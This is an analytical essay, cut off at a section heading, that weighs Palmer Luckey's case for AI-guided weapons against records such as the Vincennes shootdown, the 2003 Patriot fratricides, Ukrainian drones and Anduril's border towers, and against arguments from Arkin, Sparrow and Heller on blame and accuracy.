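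Buildings are also much harder to tell apart than Luckey's bus and tank, because a naval headquarters may look like an office or a school. The Navy would have to decide what level of certainty the software needs before it overrides an order, and where a missile should come down if its strike is aborted. Iran could also disguise its barracks as schools, for example by painting a football pitch beside each one.

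A check on the target list would have been simpler. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope software will compare military databases with public services such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a person to review. The school had a website and a social media presence, so such a check might well have caught the error. This would also be AI, but it would run before the launch, when an analyst still had time to look.

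Minab therefore doesn't refute Luckey's claim about the mine, which concerns a weapon's ability to recognize what is in front of it. It is more of a problem for his general claim on Fox that people who kill in war should use the best technology available. The United States destroyed a school using an advanced targeting system and a very accurate missile. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), sees the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

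The same kind of mistake can happen without AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Yugoslavia, an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The bombs landed where the crew had aimed them, but the CIA had given the wrong location for the intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency. The military databases that should have revealed the mistake still had the embassy at its old address.

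### Aegis and Iran Air Flight 655

Air-defense systems larger than the close-in guns Luckey cited at TED have a longer public record of mistakes. One such system is Aegis, which connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Its crew can set it to fire automatically, but in its worst accident the captain gave the order to fire.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

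Aegis correctly recorded that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship and that they had picked up a military code. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the equipment had worked as designed and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread the data.

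This is one of the better cases for Luckey. A machine that compared the plane's climb and code with those of an airliner might have advised the captain to hold fire, without being affected by fear. But the ship's computer already had correct data, which the people making the decision misunderstood, partly because of how the ship's displays were designed. The displays showed altitude without directly showing whether it was rising or falling, so a sailor had to compare readings in the middle of a battle.

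### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, itself misidentified targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification transponder had apparently failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the computer's classification and fired. British investigators found that the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.

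On 2 April, another battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and fired at it. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the shooting in his book *Army of None* (2018). An officer had ordered the crew to ready the launchers without realizing that the system was in automatic mode and would fire by itself.

A person approved the shot at the Tornado but had no independent way to check the classification. In the other case, people set the conditions for firing, but nobody chose that particular shot. Better recognition could have saved both aircraft, since neither looks much like a missile. But the weapon already had software for telling aircraft from missiles, and that software misclassified them.

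Patriot was also effective. A review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, credited it with eight confirmed successes and one probable one against nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the same period, or more than 4,500 for every missile. Missiles were therefore even rarer than tanks on the imaginary road, which had 500 civilian vehicles for every tank, so some mistakes were likely. The board also criticized crews' largely automatic operation of Patriot and their training to trust its software.

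Neither Aegis nor Patriot used the neural networks that Luckey has in mind. Modern software can use far more information than Patriot's old rules, which relied largely on an object's speed, height and path. A crew with a few seconds to decide would still have trouble checking whether the software was right.

### Drones that steer themselves in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine should provide more recent evidence. Both sides use small attack drones that a pilot flies using video from the drone. Jamming often cuts the connection just before the drone arrives, so engineers have added software for the final approach. The pilot picks a target on the screen, the software locks on to it, and the drone follows it for the last few hundred meters even if the signal fails.

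Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about seven ordinary drones for each hit, but fewer than two with the software. The smarter weapon has an advantage here because fewer drones would fly off course and explode near people their pilots didn't intend to hit.

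However, a hit rate doesn't measure whether the pilot identified the target correctly. If the pilot mistakes a farmer's pickup for a military one, good guidance makes the farmer more likely to die. These drones also aren't autonomous weapons, since the pilot still picks the target, whereas Luckey's mine would have to pick its own.

Ukrainian developers have been less satisfied with software that finds its own targets. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes Matviyuk, a developer at the Ukrainian company Aero Center, as saying that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because of camouflage. That figure covers missed targets and doesn't show how often the software picks out a civilian vehicle. But the article links Ukrainian drone companies' caution to the risk of harming bystanders. Matviyuk's company also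 sells these drones, so it has little reason to exaggerate their faults.

Livingstone also cites Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old for this technology and are a poor guide to how Maven performs now, but they show that the military was already using Maven to find targets when it was less accurate than the people it assisted.

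No public study from 2025 or 2026 seems to give a misidentification rate for self-guiding drones in combat. Such a rate would be difficult to calculate because the drone destroys itself, its video may cut out before impact, and investigators often can't reach the site. Soldiers also have little incentive to report hitting a civilian.

A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in Ukraine's Kherson province, killing almost 150 people in less than a year. The operators could see their victims on video, so poor recognition did not cause these deaths. Better recognition protects civilians only if the person using the weapon wants to spare them. Luckey implicitly acknowledges this when he says that evil people worry him more than advanced AI does.

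### Anduril's weapons in tests and combat

Anduril supplied Ukraine with Ghost reconnaissance drones and Altius attack drones. In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukraine's security service had stopped using the Altius in 2024 because the drones crashed and missed their targets. Anduril is not known to have published figures on the targets its weapons have hit in Ukraine or any civilians they have harmed.

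The *Journal* also described failures in American tests. More than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's software stopped working during a Navy exercise off California in May 2025. That August, a test of the company's Anvil interceptor started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril said such problems were typical of weapons development and did not reveal fundamental flaws in its technology.

More recent news has been mixed. A rocket motor exploded at Anduril's Mississippi test site in the summer of 2026. The company called this routine, while insiders said the schedule was slipping (Popa, 2026, *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site*). The company's Fury jet has flown alongside crewed F-35 fighters (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*).

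None of these reports describes a weapon mistaking a civilian for an enemy, so they are evidence about the weapons' reliability, not their ability to tell civilians from enemies. Anduril also has a point about testing, since a company that never has a failure is probably not testing hard enough. The Ukrainian complaint is more serious because soldiers were already relying on the drones. A drone that crashes may also kill someone its camera would have identified as a civilian.

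### Anduril's towers on the Mexican border

The best public evidence about Anduril's recognition software comes from surveillance towers it builds for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The towers use AI to detect and distinguish people, vehicles and animals, and to alert Border Patrol agents. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, *MIT Technology Review*, September 2026) investigates the border's towers.

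*MIT Technology Review* compared nearly 4,000 places where people had found human remains with the locations of nearly 600 towers. More than 1,050 people had died within the towers' advertised range since 2015, according to *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026), a summary by Newsroom America. Elbit Systems and General Dynamics built some of the towers. Just over 110 of the deaths, about a tenth, occurred within range of autonomous towers that Anduril has built since 2021.

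Those figures can't show which company's towers work best. Anduril's towers have been up for less time, and more people may cross near some towers than others. The total is also an undercount, partly because CBP doesn't publish a complete map of the towers.

José Morales Bernal, whose case involves only Anduril's towers, died in April 2024. He crossed into New Mexico within range of three of them, but landfill workers spotted him first. He was later found dead of exposure 360 feet (110 meters) from the nearest tower. The case of Graciela Gómez Hernández is less clear. She died in California in September 2025, a mile from a General Dynamics tower and 1.4 miles from an Anduril one, according to *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026). The Anduril tower was on the other side of a hill, so its cameras may never have had a view of her.

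A death near a tower can have several causes, even when the view is clear. *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) lists broken equipment, algorithms that failed to detect people, and agents who did not respond to alerts. Current and former agents and officials told the magazine that software had classified groups of people as cattle and that there were too few agents to answer every alert.

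Anduril responded that CBP operates the towers after delivery and that an incident nearby does not mean a tower missed anyone. It is therefore fair to object to counting all 110 deaths as failures of Anduril's software. But the Border Patrol does not formally investigate whether its towers should have detected people who died, so there is no official count of the failures the software caused.

The cattle mistake is the most relevant to Luckey's argument. Confusing people with cows would not set off a mine that fires only at tanks, because the mine would ignore both. But the mistake would matter for a weapon that checks for bystanders before it attacks. If the software mistook villagers beside a tank for cattle, the weapon could fire because it had detected no people nearby.

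### Guided bombs, unguided bombs and civilian deaths

A fair test of Luckey's claim would compare civilian deaths in two similar groups of attacks, one with smart weapons and one with dumb ones. No army has published such a comparison for AI. The closest evidence is about guidance systems, which steer a bomb to the place its user has chosen.

The 1999 air war over Yugoslavia offers some support for more precise weapons. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths from NATO's bombing. Cluster bombs, which were unguided and scattered small bomblets over a wide area, killed 90 to 150 of those civilians, although they made up less than a tenth of the bombs. The comparison is rough because NATO used cluster bombs and guided bombs on different kinds of target, but it is consistent with the idea that weapons that scatter explosives widely are more dangerous to bystanders.

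In Afghanistan, drone strikes were about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties, even though drones can watch a target for hours and carry guided weapons. Larry Lewis, then a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses, found this using classified military data from 2010 and 2011. He and his co-author, Sarah Holewinski, recommended better training for drone crews. The drones weren't autonomous, but the result shows that a more advanced system can do worse if its users are less prepared.

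Guided weapons also killed many civilians in the war against the Islamic State. The New York Times obtained the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the air war in the Middle East since 2014. The assessments revealed flawed intelligence and rushed, often imprecise targeting. In Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, American forces saw a man drag a child into a fighting position, mistook the child for an "unknown heavy object," and struck the building.

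Better recognition might have saved that child. The *Times* found that misidentification was a major factor in 17% of the incidents at the sites its reporters visited, but those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilians killed or injured. If those sites were typical, software that never mistook a civilian for a fighter could have prevented a large share of the casualties, but not most of them. Some civilians die because nobody knows they are inside a building, and others because commanders know and attack anyway.

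AI's own effect is even harder to measure, because armies usually introduce it together with new sensors, new weapons and faster procedures. They may also use their best weapons in crowded cities, where any attack is more dangerous. That would make those weapons look worse than they are. And a system that makes each attack safer can still increase the total harm if it makes attacks easier to carry out. If AI halved the number of civilians killed per strike but led to three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by half. Strikes in Iran hit 13,000 targets within a month, but nobody can say how many would have been hit without Maven.

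Lewis, who later advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards." Without such checks, an army can't know whether AI is making its mistakes more or less common. Lewis also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them. The Trump administration reportedly made deep cuts to a Pentagon program for studying and reducing such harm.

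## Is the choice really between smart and dumb weapons?

Luckey told CBS News that the question is not "between smart weapons and no weapons" but between smart weapons and dumb ones. If that were true, anybody who objected to an AI mine would be choosing the pressure plate. An argument that offers two options and leaves out others that are really available is called a false dilemma. An army that wants to stop tanks on a road has at least four further options:

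- A soldier watches the road and fires the mine by wire or radio. The mine can carry as good a camera as any smart mine.
- Soldiers lay a mine that selects its own targets, but keep it switched off unless they can see the road.
- The army lets a weapon select targets, but only of certain kinds, in a certain place and for a limited time.
- The army lays no mine. It digs ditches, sets out concrete obstacles or blows up a bridge, and covers the road with artillery or missile crews.

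All of these have drawbacks. A soldier who watches a road may be shot, and enemy engineers can fill in a ditch. But none of them requires a worse sensor. Luckey's two options conflate how well a weapon can recognize things with who decides that it fires. An army can improve recognition without giving up the decision to fire, for instance by sending a sharper picture to the soldier with the trigger.

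### What the critics propose

In 2016, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons. Their position comes closest to the refusal that Luckey attacks. The two groups wanted a person to control each attack, but they didn't object to good sensors. They argued that a weapon can leave the firing decision to a person and still track targets with technology comparable to that of a fully autonomous weapon.

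Their proposal could still have produced the result Luckey complains about. They distinguished autonomous weapons from "automatic" ones, which carry out a fixed sequence in simple surroundings, and a pressure mine looks more like the automatic kind. A ban based on that distinction might have outlawed a mine that spares buses and left the TM-62M legal. Luckey's complaint would then be fair, although Human Rights Watch has also campaigned against anti-vehicle mines that people can set off. The group has since called for a treaty that would "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, according to WFDD, a public radio station.

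Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organizations, also wants a mixture of bans and rules. The coalition's *Our policies* proposes to ban weapons that use sensors to target people, and weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, such as those whose location or duration the user cannot limit. Other autonomous weapons would be legal if their users understood them and where they would operate. A TM-62M without a timer stays live for years, so if a pressure plate counts as a sensor, these rules would restrict the dumb mine more than an AI mine that attacks only tanks and then expires.

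The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls mines that their victims set off "rudimentary autonomous weapons", and distinguishes them from mines that a soldier detonates. The paper also says that the duty to take precautions may require an army to use another weapon, including a non-autonomous one, if it would let a person step in before the strike or warn civilians. A commander therefore couldn't justify a smart mine just by showing that it was better than one with a pressure plate.

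None of these groups asks for less capable sensors. Even Anduril's chief executive, Schimpf, describes the choice differently from Luckey. He told the reporters quoted by WFDD that AI weapons are "not about taking humans out of the loop" but about making human decision-makers more effective and accountable.

### Jamming

Luckey has an answer to people who prefer remote control. In his TED talk, *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, he said that an enemy only has to "break the remote part" to stop a remotely piloted weapon. He saw no moral high ground in telling an enemy that it can win by jamming, or drowning out, the radio signals that connect a weapon to its operator. At Pepperdine, he made a similar point about larger bombs.

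Michigan Public (2024) reported that jamming often made Ukraine's cheap civilian drones useless, and that Ukraine was looking for autonomous systems that Russia would find difficult to stop. But engineers have also found ways around jamming that let a person choose the target. The Ukrainian drones that lock on to a target their pilot has picked can finish the attack without a signal, and the ICRC doesn't count such a drone as an autonomous weapon. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind them, so radio jamming can't affect them. Luckey's choice at Pepperdine, between a weapon that can get past jamming and a bigger bomb, therefore leaves open whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

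A cable is even easier to use with a mine, because the mine doesn't move. Shellfire can cut the cable, and the soldier at the other end has to stay nearby. Still, jamming is a much better argument for autonomy in a submarine on a months-long mission than in a mine beside a road.

Jamming also weakens Luckey's assurance that every Anduril weapon has a kill switch, because an enemy who can jam the controls can probably jam a radio-operated kill switch too. Anduril could make a weapon shut down whenever it loses contact, but then the enemy could defeat it by jamming. If the weapon instead keeps fighting, nobody can call it back until the link returns.

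### One operator and a hundred aircraft

Luckey's other objection to remote control is that large wars "don't lend themselves to a one-to-one ratio of people to systems." He told CBS News that having one person command 100 aircraft would be easier than putting a pilot in each and would risk fewer American lives. At TED, he called AI the only way to keep up with China's numbers and said China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States.

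Whether that one person could also approve every attack depends on how often the aircraft find possible targets. Suppose each of the 100 finds one every ten hours. The operator gets ten requests an hour and has six minutes for each. If each aircraft finds one every ten minutes, the operator gets 600 requests an hour and has six seconds for each, far less than the minute the Patriot crew had before it shot down the Tornado, and approval would be a formality. Luckey is right about battles with that many requests, but he can't show from the number of aircraft alone that every large war is like that.

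A mine needs far fewer decisions because it fires once and may wait weeks for a tank. A few soldiers with a good view could handle many mines, though not enough to cover a whole border.

Much of the labor that Luckey wants to save doesn't involve choosing targets. He told the Hoover Institution that the US Navy needs about a thousand ships and could crew them only by automating most jobs on board. He imagined an aircraft carrier with 120 people instead of 5,000, and expected lightly crewed ships to be much more common than uncrewed ones. The people aboard a ship that steers itself and needs less maintenance can still decide whether to fire.

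### Is Pandora's box already open?

When journalists warn him not to open Pandora's box, Luckey replies that it has been open for decades. He told his TED audience that critics are really asking to "shove it back in and close it again," according to Defence Connect. Besides traps, sea mines and ships' guns, his examples there included Aegis and anti-radiation missiles. He said anti-radiation missiles predate the Vietnam War. The first American one used in combat, the Shrike, entered service during the war, but this hardly affects his point, since the Shrike is about 60 years old.

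The ICRC agrees that armies already use autonomous weapons, but says the typical targets are missiles, radars and warships. Most of the weapons operate only where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out, many are fixed in place, and a person who can intervene supervises almost all of them. Even with such limits, Aegis and Patriot crews have killed people by mistake. Luckey's examples show that armies can use autonomy within narrow limits, much like those the ICRC wants to put in a treaty, but they are poor evidence for using a drone that hunts trucks in a town.

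Governments have also regulated mines, one of Luckey's examples, for more than a century. A 1907 Hague convention prohibited drifting contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. The Ottawa Convention later banned anti-personnel land mines, which armies had used for generations, and the ICRC credits it with a vast decrease in victims. But the ICRC also concedes that bans work best before anyone has used the weapon, as with blinding lasers in 1995, and that military powers are reluctant to give up a weapon before their rivals do. Five countries recently left the Ottawa Convention, which shows how hard such bans are to maintain. Luckey is right that weapons are hard to give up once they are in use, but states have partly managed it.

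### "Problem by problem"

At TED, Luckey said people should judge AI weapons "problem by problem," a more careful standard than either his slogan or his opponents'. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions offers some support for this approach, because it bans most of them but in effect allows a smart version. As the ICRC explains, it exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each can detect and engage a single target and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features.

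Human Rights Watch draws the opposite lesson from cluster munitions. Before the treaty, their supporters often argued that an army could lawfully fire them at a lone military target in the desert, but armies used them in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Human Rights Watch expects armies to do the same with autonomous weapons once they have stockpiled them.

Both lessons can be right. Judging problem by problem is safer when the limits are part of the weapon, because a self-destruct mechanism stays with the weapon wherever commanders use it. If a weapon is considered acceptable only because it will be used in deserts, people are protected only as long as commanders keep it there.

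Somebody also has to judge whether a weapon meets Luckey's standard. Current Affairs reports that when he was asked whether companies should make offensive weapons with no human decision-maker in the loop, he answered, "What defines offensive? What defines no human in the loop?" Those are fair questions, but anyone who applied his standard would have to answer them. He also believes manufacturers shouldn't impose their own ethical limits on the government, which leaves the judgment to the governments that buy the weapons. In 2016, Human Rights Watch found that fewer than 30 governments were known to have a process for reviewing new weapons.

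### Sauer's niche case

Sauer has done for one weapon roughly what Luckey recommends. He had previously argued that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. But armies already accept that an anti-tank mine selects and attacks its target by itself, and such mines are generally legal. Since no person chooses the mine's target now, adding AI takes no decision away from anyone and changes only how well the mine selects.

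Sauer breaks meaningful human control into three parts: the operator can foresee what the weapon will do, can take back control of it, and can be held responsible for the outcome. His imagined AI mine is more predictable than the old PARM because its target profile is narrower, and it gives soldiers more control because they can switch it off by radio. Both changes make it easier to hold the soldiers responsible. He concludes that for these mines, more and smarter autonomy is "straightforwardly better" than less.

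This strongly supports Luckey's example, even though it comes from somebody who doesn't share his general view. But Sauer calls anti-tank mines a "niche case" and points out that they are stationary. He still wants a binding agreement that requires meaningful human control wherever weapons use autonomy. He thinks a blanket ban is impossible, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. If governments can't agree on a treaty, he wants them at least to develop shared norms and best practices. Norms and best practices are more realistic for now, because the November talks in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

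Sauer's conclusion depends on comparing the AI mine with an older mine. If the army would otherwise have left the road open, or had a soldier detonate the mine, the AI mine could add to the danger. The conclusion also depends on the AI mine making fewer mistakes in the field than the mine it replaces, which no public test has shown.

### From a mine to a drone that searches

Suppose an army puts the same software in a drone that circles over a district and attacks any T-72 it finds. The drone may be useful, but Sauer's argument no longer applies to it.

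A pressure mine explodes under anything heavy enough, so adding AI lets it make distinctions it couldn't make before. An ordinary attack drone attacks nothing until a pilot picks a target, so adding AI replaces the pilot's judgment. The AI in a drone therefore has to do better than a pilot, which is a much higher standard than doing better than a pressure plate.

The drone also examines more vehicles than the mine. Suppose the software mistakes 1 in 10,000 heavy civilian vehicles for a tank, and that its mistakes are independent. A mine on a road with 330 such vehicles a day has about a 3% chance of making at least one mistake that day. A drone that examines 5,000 of them in one flight has about a 39% chance. But the drone's flight ends within hours, while the mine may stay active for weeks.

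Soldiers who lay a mine can fence off the field and find out who uses the road, but they can't fence off a whole district. The ICRC says that under the law of war, whoever activates an autonomous weapon must assess in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and period in which it will operate. The larger the area and the longer the operation, the more likely something will change after the assessment. For example, refugees might take a different road.

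Luckey has a partial answer. He told the Hoover Institution that engineers can write "formally verifiable software" for AI weapons, whose behavior they can check mathematically, and that it can respond the same way every time. But a program that always gives the same answer to the same picture may still be wrong every time. A moving drone also keeps seeing vehicles from new angles and against new backgrounds, and the radar network described earlier did badly in those conditions.

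Some weapons that search for their own targets would still do well under Luckey's test. Israel's Harpy, in use since the 1990s, circles for hours and dives on air-defense radars, which emit signals that a bus doesn't. A weapon that looks for destroyers far out at sea also has a distinctive target and few civilians around it. A drone that looks for pickups near a town has neither advantage.

### Safer weapons, used more often

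More frequent use can cancel out the benefit of better accuracy, as with the AI-assisted strikes discussed earlier. Suppose an army uses a crude weapon 100 times and harms civilians in 1 use out of 10, causing 10 incidents. If it then buys a smarter weapon that harms civilians in 1 use out of 50 but uses it 1,000 times, it causes 20 incidents.

Armies might well use such weapons more, because they are cheap to build in large numbers and put fewer of their own soldiers at risk. Luckey presents this as an advantage, saying Anduril's software makes it possible to deploy "millions of weapons without risking millions of lives." Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that autonomy could shift the harm of war from armies onto civilians. The same could happen with mines if commanders who can switch them off for their own traffic start mining roads they would once have left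 open.

However, the objection assumes that all 900 extra uses are additional attacks. Some might replace attacks that the army would otherwise have made with the crude weapon.

| Extra uses that replace a crude attack | Incidents if the army had only the crude weapon | Incidents with the smart weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 900 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 of 900 | 20 | 20 |
| 900 of 900 | 100 | 20 |

With these numbers, the smart weapon is the better choice if more than one in nine of the extra uses replaces a crude attack. Luckey's case is therefore stronger in an ongoing war, where the alternative is often an artillery barrage, than where the alternative is not to attack.

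The war on Iran doesn't show which row of the table is closest to reality, but it may affect how widely armies use such weapons. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Drones and the War in Iran*, a panelist thought the pace of the strikes showed other militaries how useful these systems are. If those militaries buy similar systems, attacks could increase well beyond this war.

### Would better weapons prevent wars?

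Luckey could answer that good weapons reduce the number of attacks by preventing wars. At TED, he said that Putin invaded Ukraine because he believed he could win, and that countries go to war only when they disagree about who will win. At Pepperdine, according to Gizmodo, he said that a weaker nation that knows it will lose usually gives in. He wants America's allies to be "prickly porcupines" that nobody wants to step on.

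The theory has serious support. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits this well, since Russia's leaders seem to have expected a quick victory. Luckey also regards nuclear weapons as one of the most stabilizing forces in history, and the United States and the Soviet Union did avoid fighting each other directly.

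But AI weapons may be a poor way to make relative strength clear. Countries can count each other's tanks and missile silos by satellite, but they can't see how good each other's software is. If each side trusts its own software more than the other's, they will disagree more about who would win, and on Luckey's theory that makes war more likely. His answer to Kissinger, that an AI fighter can behave predictably, doesn't solve this problem, because the fighter's makers could not have tested it against the software in the enemy aircraft it would meet. Human Rights Watch also fears that such weapons could act so fast that a conflict would get out of control.

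Wars can also start for other reasons. Current Affairs cites the First World War and the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that governments can stumble into a disastrous war, or close to one, because they miscalculate or feel unable to back down. The essay also quotes Andrew Bacevich, a historian and former US Army colonel, who argued that belief in military power tempts people to use it. Luckey acknowledged at Pepperdine that his reasoning works badly for ideological enemies such as jihadists.

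The war on Iran fits poorly with Luckey's theory. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Iran gave up on the conventional fight from the start because it knew it would lose. The two sides apparently disagreed little about who had the stronger conventional forces, but the stronger side attacked anyway, and Iran looked for other ways to fight.

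Experience with machine guns and drones gives little reason to expect better weapons to shorten wars. Richard Gatling wrote in 1877 that a gun that let one man do the fighting of a hundred, the ratio Luckey now gives for aircraft, would reduce the need for large armies. Machine guns instead helped produce the long stalemate of the First World War, in which millions fought. The war in Ukraine has gone on for years, although both sides use drones on an enormous scale. Neither case shows what would have happened without the new weapons, so better weapons might still make wars shorter or smaller.

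Luckey's deterrence argument works best for land mines, the weapon in his example. A minefield on Poland's border would make an invasion harder but could not be used to invade another country, so Russia would have little reason to attack first out of fear of it. A fleet of long-range autonomous aircraft might also deter an invasion, but its owner could use it to start a war.

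## If the weapon were accurate, would anything still be wrong?

Suppose engineers build a weapon that mistakes civilians for soldiers less often than a human soldier does. For Luckey, that would largely settle the matter, because the weapon would kill fewer people by mistake. Some philosophers would still object that nobody could fairly be blamed when the weapon killed the wrong person, and that letting a machine choose whom to kill would show those people no respect, even if they were all enemy soldiers.

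### Could a machine behave better than a soldier?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought machines could eventually do so. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he didn't expect any machine to be perfectly ethical in battle, but he was convinced that one could do better than people. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the situation is unclear, and it feels no fear or anger. It could also have better sensors than human senses and combine their data faster. Engineers could design it to avoid the human habit of distorting new information to fit expectations, which may have contributed to the *Vincennes* disaster.

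Arkin relied heavily on a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and Marines in Iraq for his evidence about soldiers. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, which included needlessly damaging property and hitting or kicking people. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

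Those disturbing figures mostly concern cruelty, while Luckey's example is about whether a weapon can recognize its target. A Marine who kicks a civilian usually knows the person is a civilian. A machine has no anger, but it will carry out a vengeful commander's orders unless its makers let it refuse. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin acknowledged that armies might be reluctant to let machines refuse orders.

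In the same essay, Arkin came close to Luckey's conclusion, writing that if robots ever obey the law of war better than soldiers do, there may be a moral duty to use them. He was more cautious than Luckey about timing, expecting success "not soon and not easily" and only in narrow situations. He also supported a moratorium until such weapons could meet international standards.

In *Robots and respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, disputes that a weapon need only do better than the average human soldier. If a soldier negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters, he points out, it is no excuse that other soldiers typically kill three. He suggests that the right standard for protecting civilians is perfection, and that beating the human average satisfies only people who judge a weapon by the number of dead.

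This works well against a soldier making excuses, but less well against a commander who has to send either a person or a machine and expects two deaths from one choice and three from the other. A commander who chose three deaths on principle would find that hard to explain to the family of the additional person killed. Sparrow accepts that anyone who mainly wants fewer civilian deaths will find accurate autonomous weapons easier to justify.

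He also considers the reply that civilians in a war zone might prefer the machine. They might, but an army that makes them choose between two dangers has coerced their consent. Likewise, the parents of the children on Luckey's bus would surely choose the smart mine over the pressure plate, but they would rather have no mine on the road at all. Their preference is a good reason for an army that is going to lay a mine to lay the safer one, but it doesn't give the army permission to mine the road.

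### Who would be to blame?

Sparrow had raised the problem of blame nine years earlier, in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft, flown by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked who should face one here:

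- **The programmers** deserve blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a machine that learns will do things they could not predict. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- **The commander** is the armed forces' usual answer. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire answers for the shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer didn't control the choice.
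- **The machine** cannot take the blame, because punishment has to make the guilty party suffer, and nobody knows how to make a machine suffer.

Sparrow likens such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to bear the blame themselves. He thinks an army may fight only if somebody can answer for the deaths it causes. In his view, this is the least it owes its enemies, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He allows for accidents in which nobody is at fault, but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

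Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, replied to this and other criticisms in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He agrees that nobody will be criminally responsible for some machine errors, but says the same is true of some human errors. A soldier who honestly mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for an enemy tank and attacks it has not committed a war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. Heller would judge the machines by whether they make such errors more often than soldiers do.

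He also thinks that having many people involved in making and using an autonomous weapon can make it easier to hold someone responsible. Suppose one kills a group of policemen because it can't tell their uniforms from military ones. The officer who switched it on may not have known about this weakness, but if the programmer did, a court could convict the programmer. The weapon's records might help prove it.

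Heller's reply is strong on criminal law, but Sparrow was also asking for moral responsibility. A soldier who fired on an ambulance can explain himself to the victims' families, apologize and lose his command, even if no court convicts him. A weapon can't show remorse, although its log might show the families exactly what its camera recorded, perhaps more reliably than a frightened soldier could remember it.

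Blame is easier to assign for a mine. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to artillery, and a mine that checks vehicles against a fixed target profile is much more like an artillery shell than his imagined aircraft. Suppose tests show that the mine mistakes 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles for a tank. An officer who lays it on the busy road imagined earlier accepts about a 5% risk that it will destroy a civilian vehicle, and should answer for taking that risk. If the manufacturer hid the error rate, it deserves much of the blame instead. If nobody measured the error rate, whoever approved the mine should answer for that.

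A secret error rate therefore threatens responsibility more than the mine's autonomy does. Sparrow's argument even partly supports Luckey, because Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines already fail his test. When one explodes, nobody has taken responsibility for deciding who dies. If a mine attacks only T-72s, somebody has at least decided that the victims will be their crews.

By 2016 Sparrow himself was less sure of the argument. He suspected that it depended on a stricter definition of autonomy than many planned weapons would meet.

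### Does killing by machine show disrespect?

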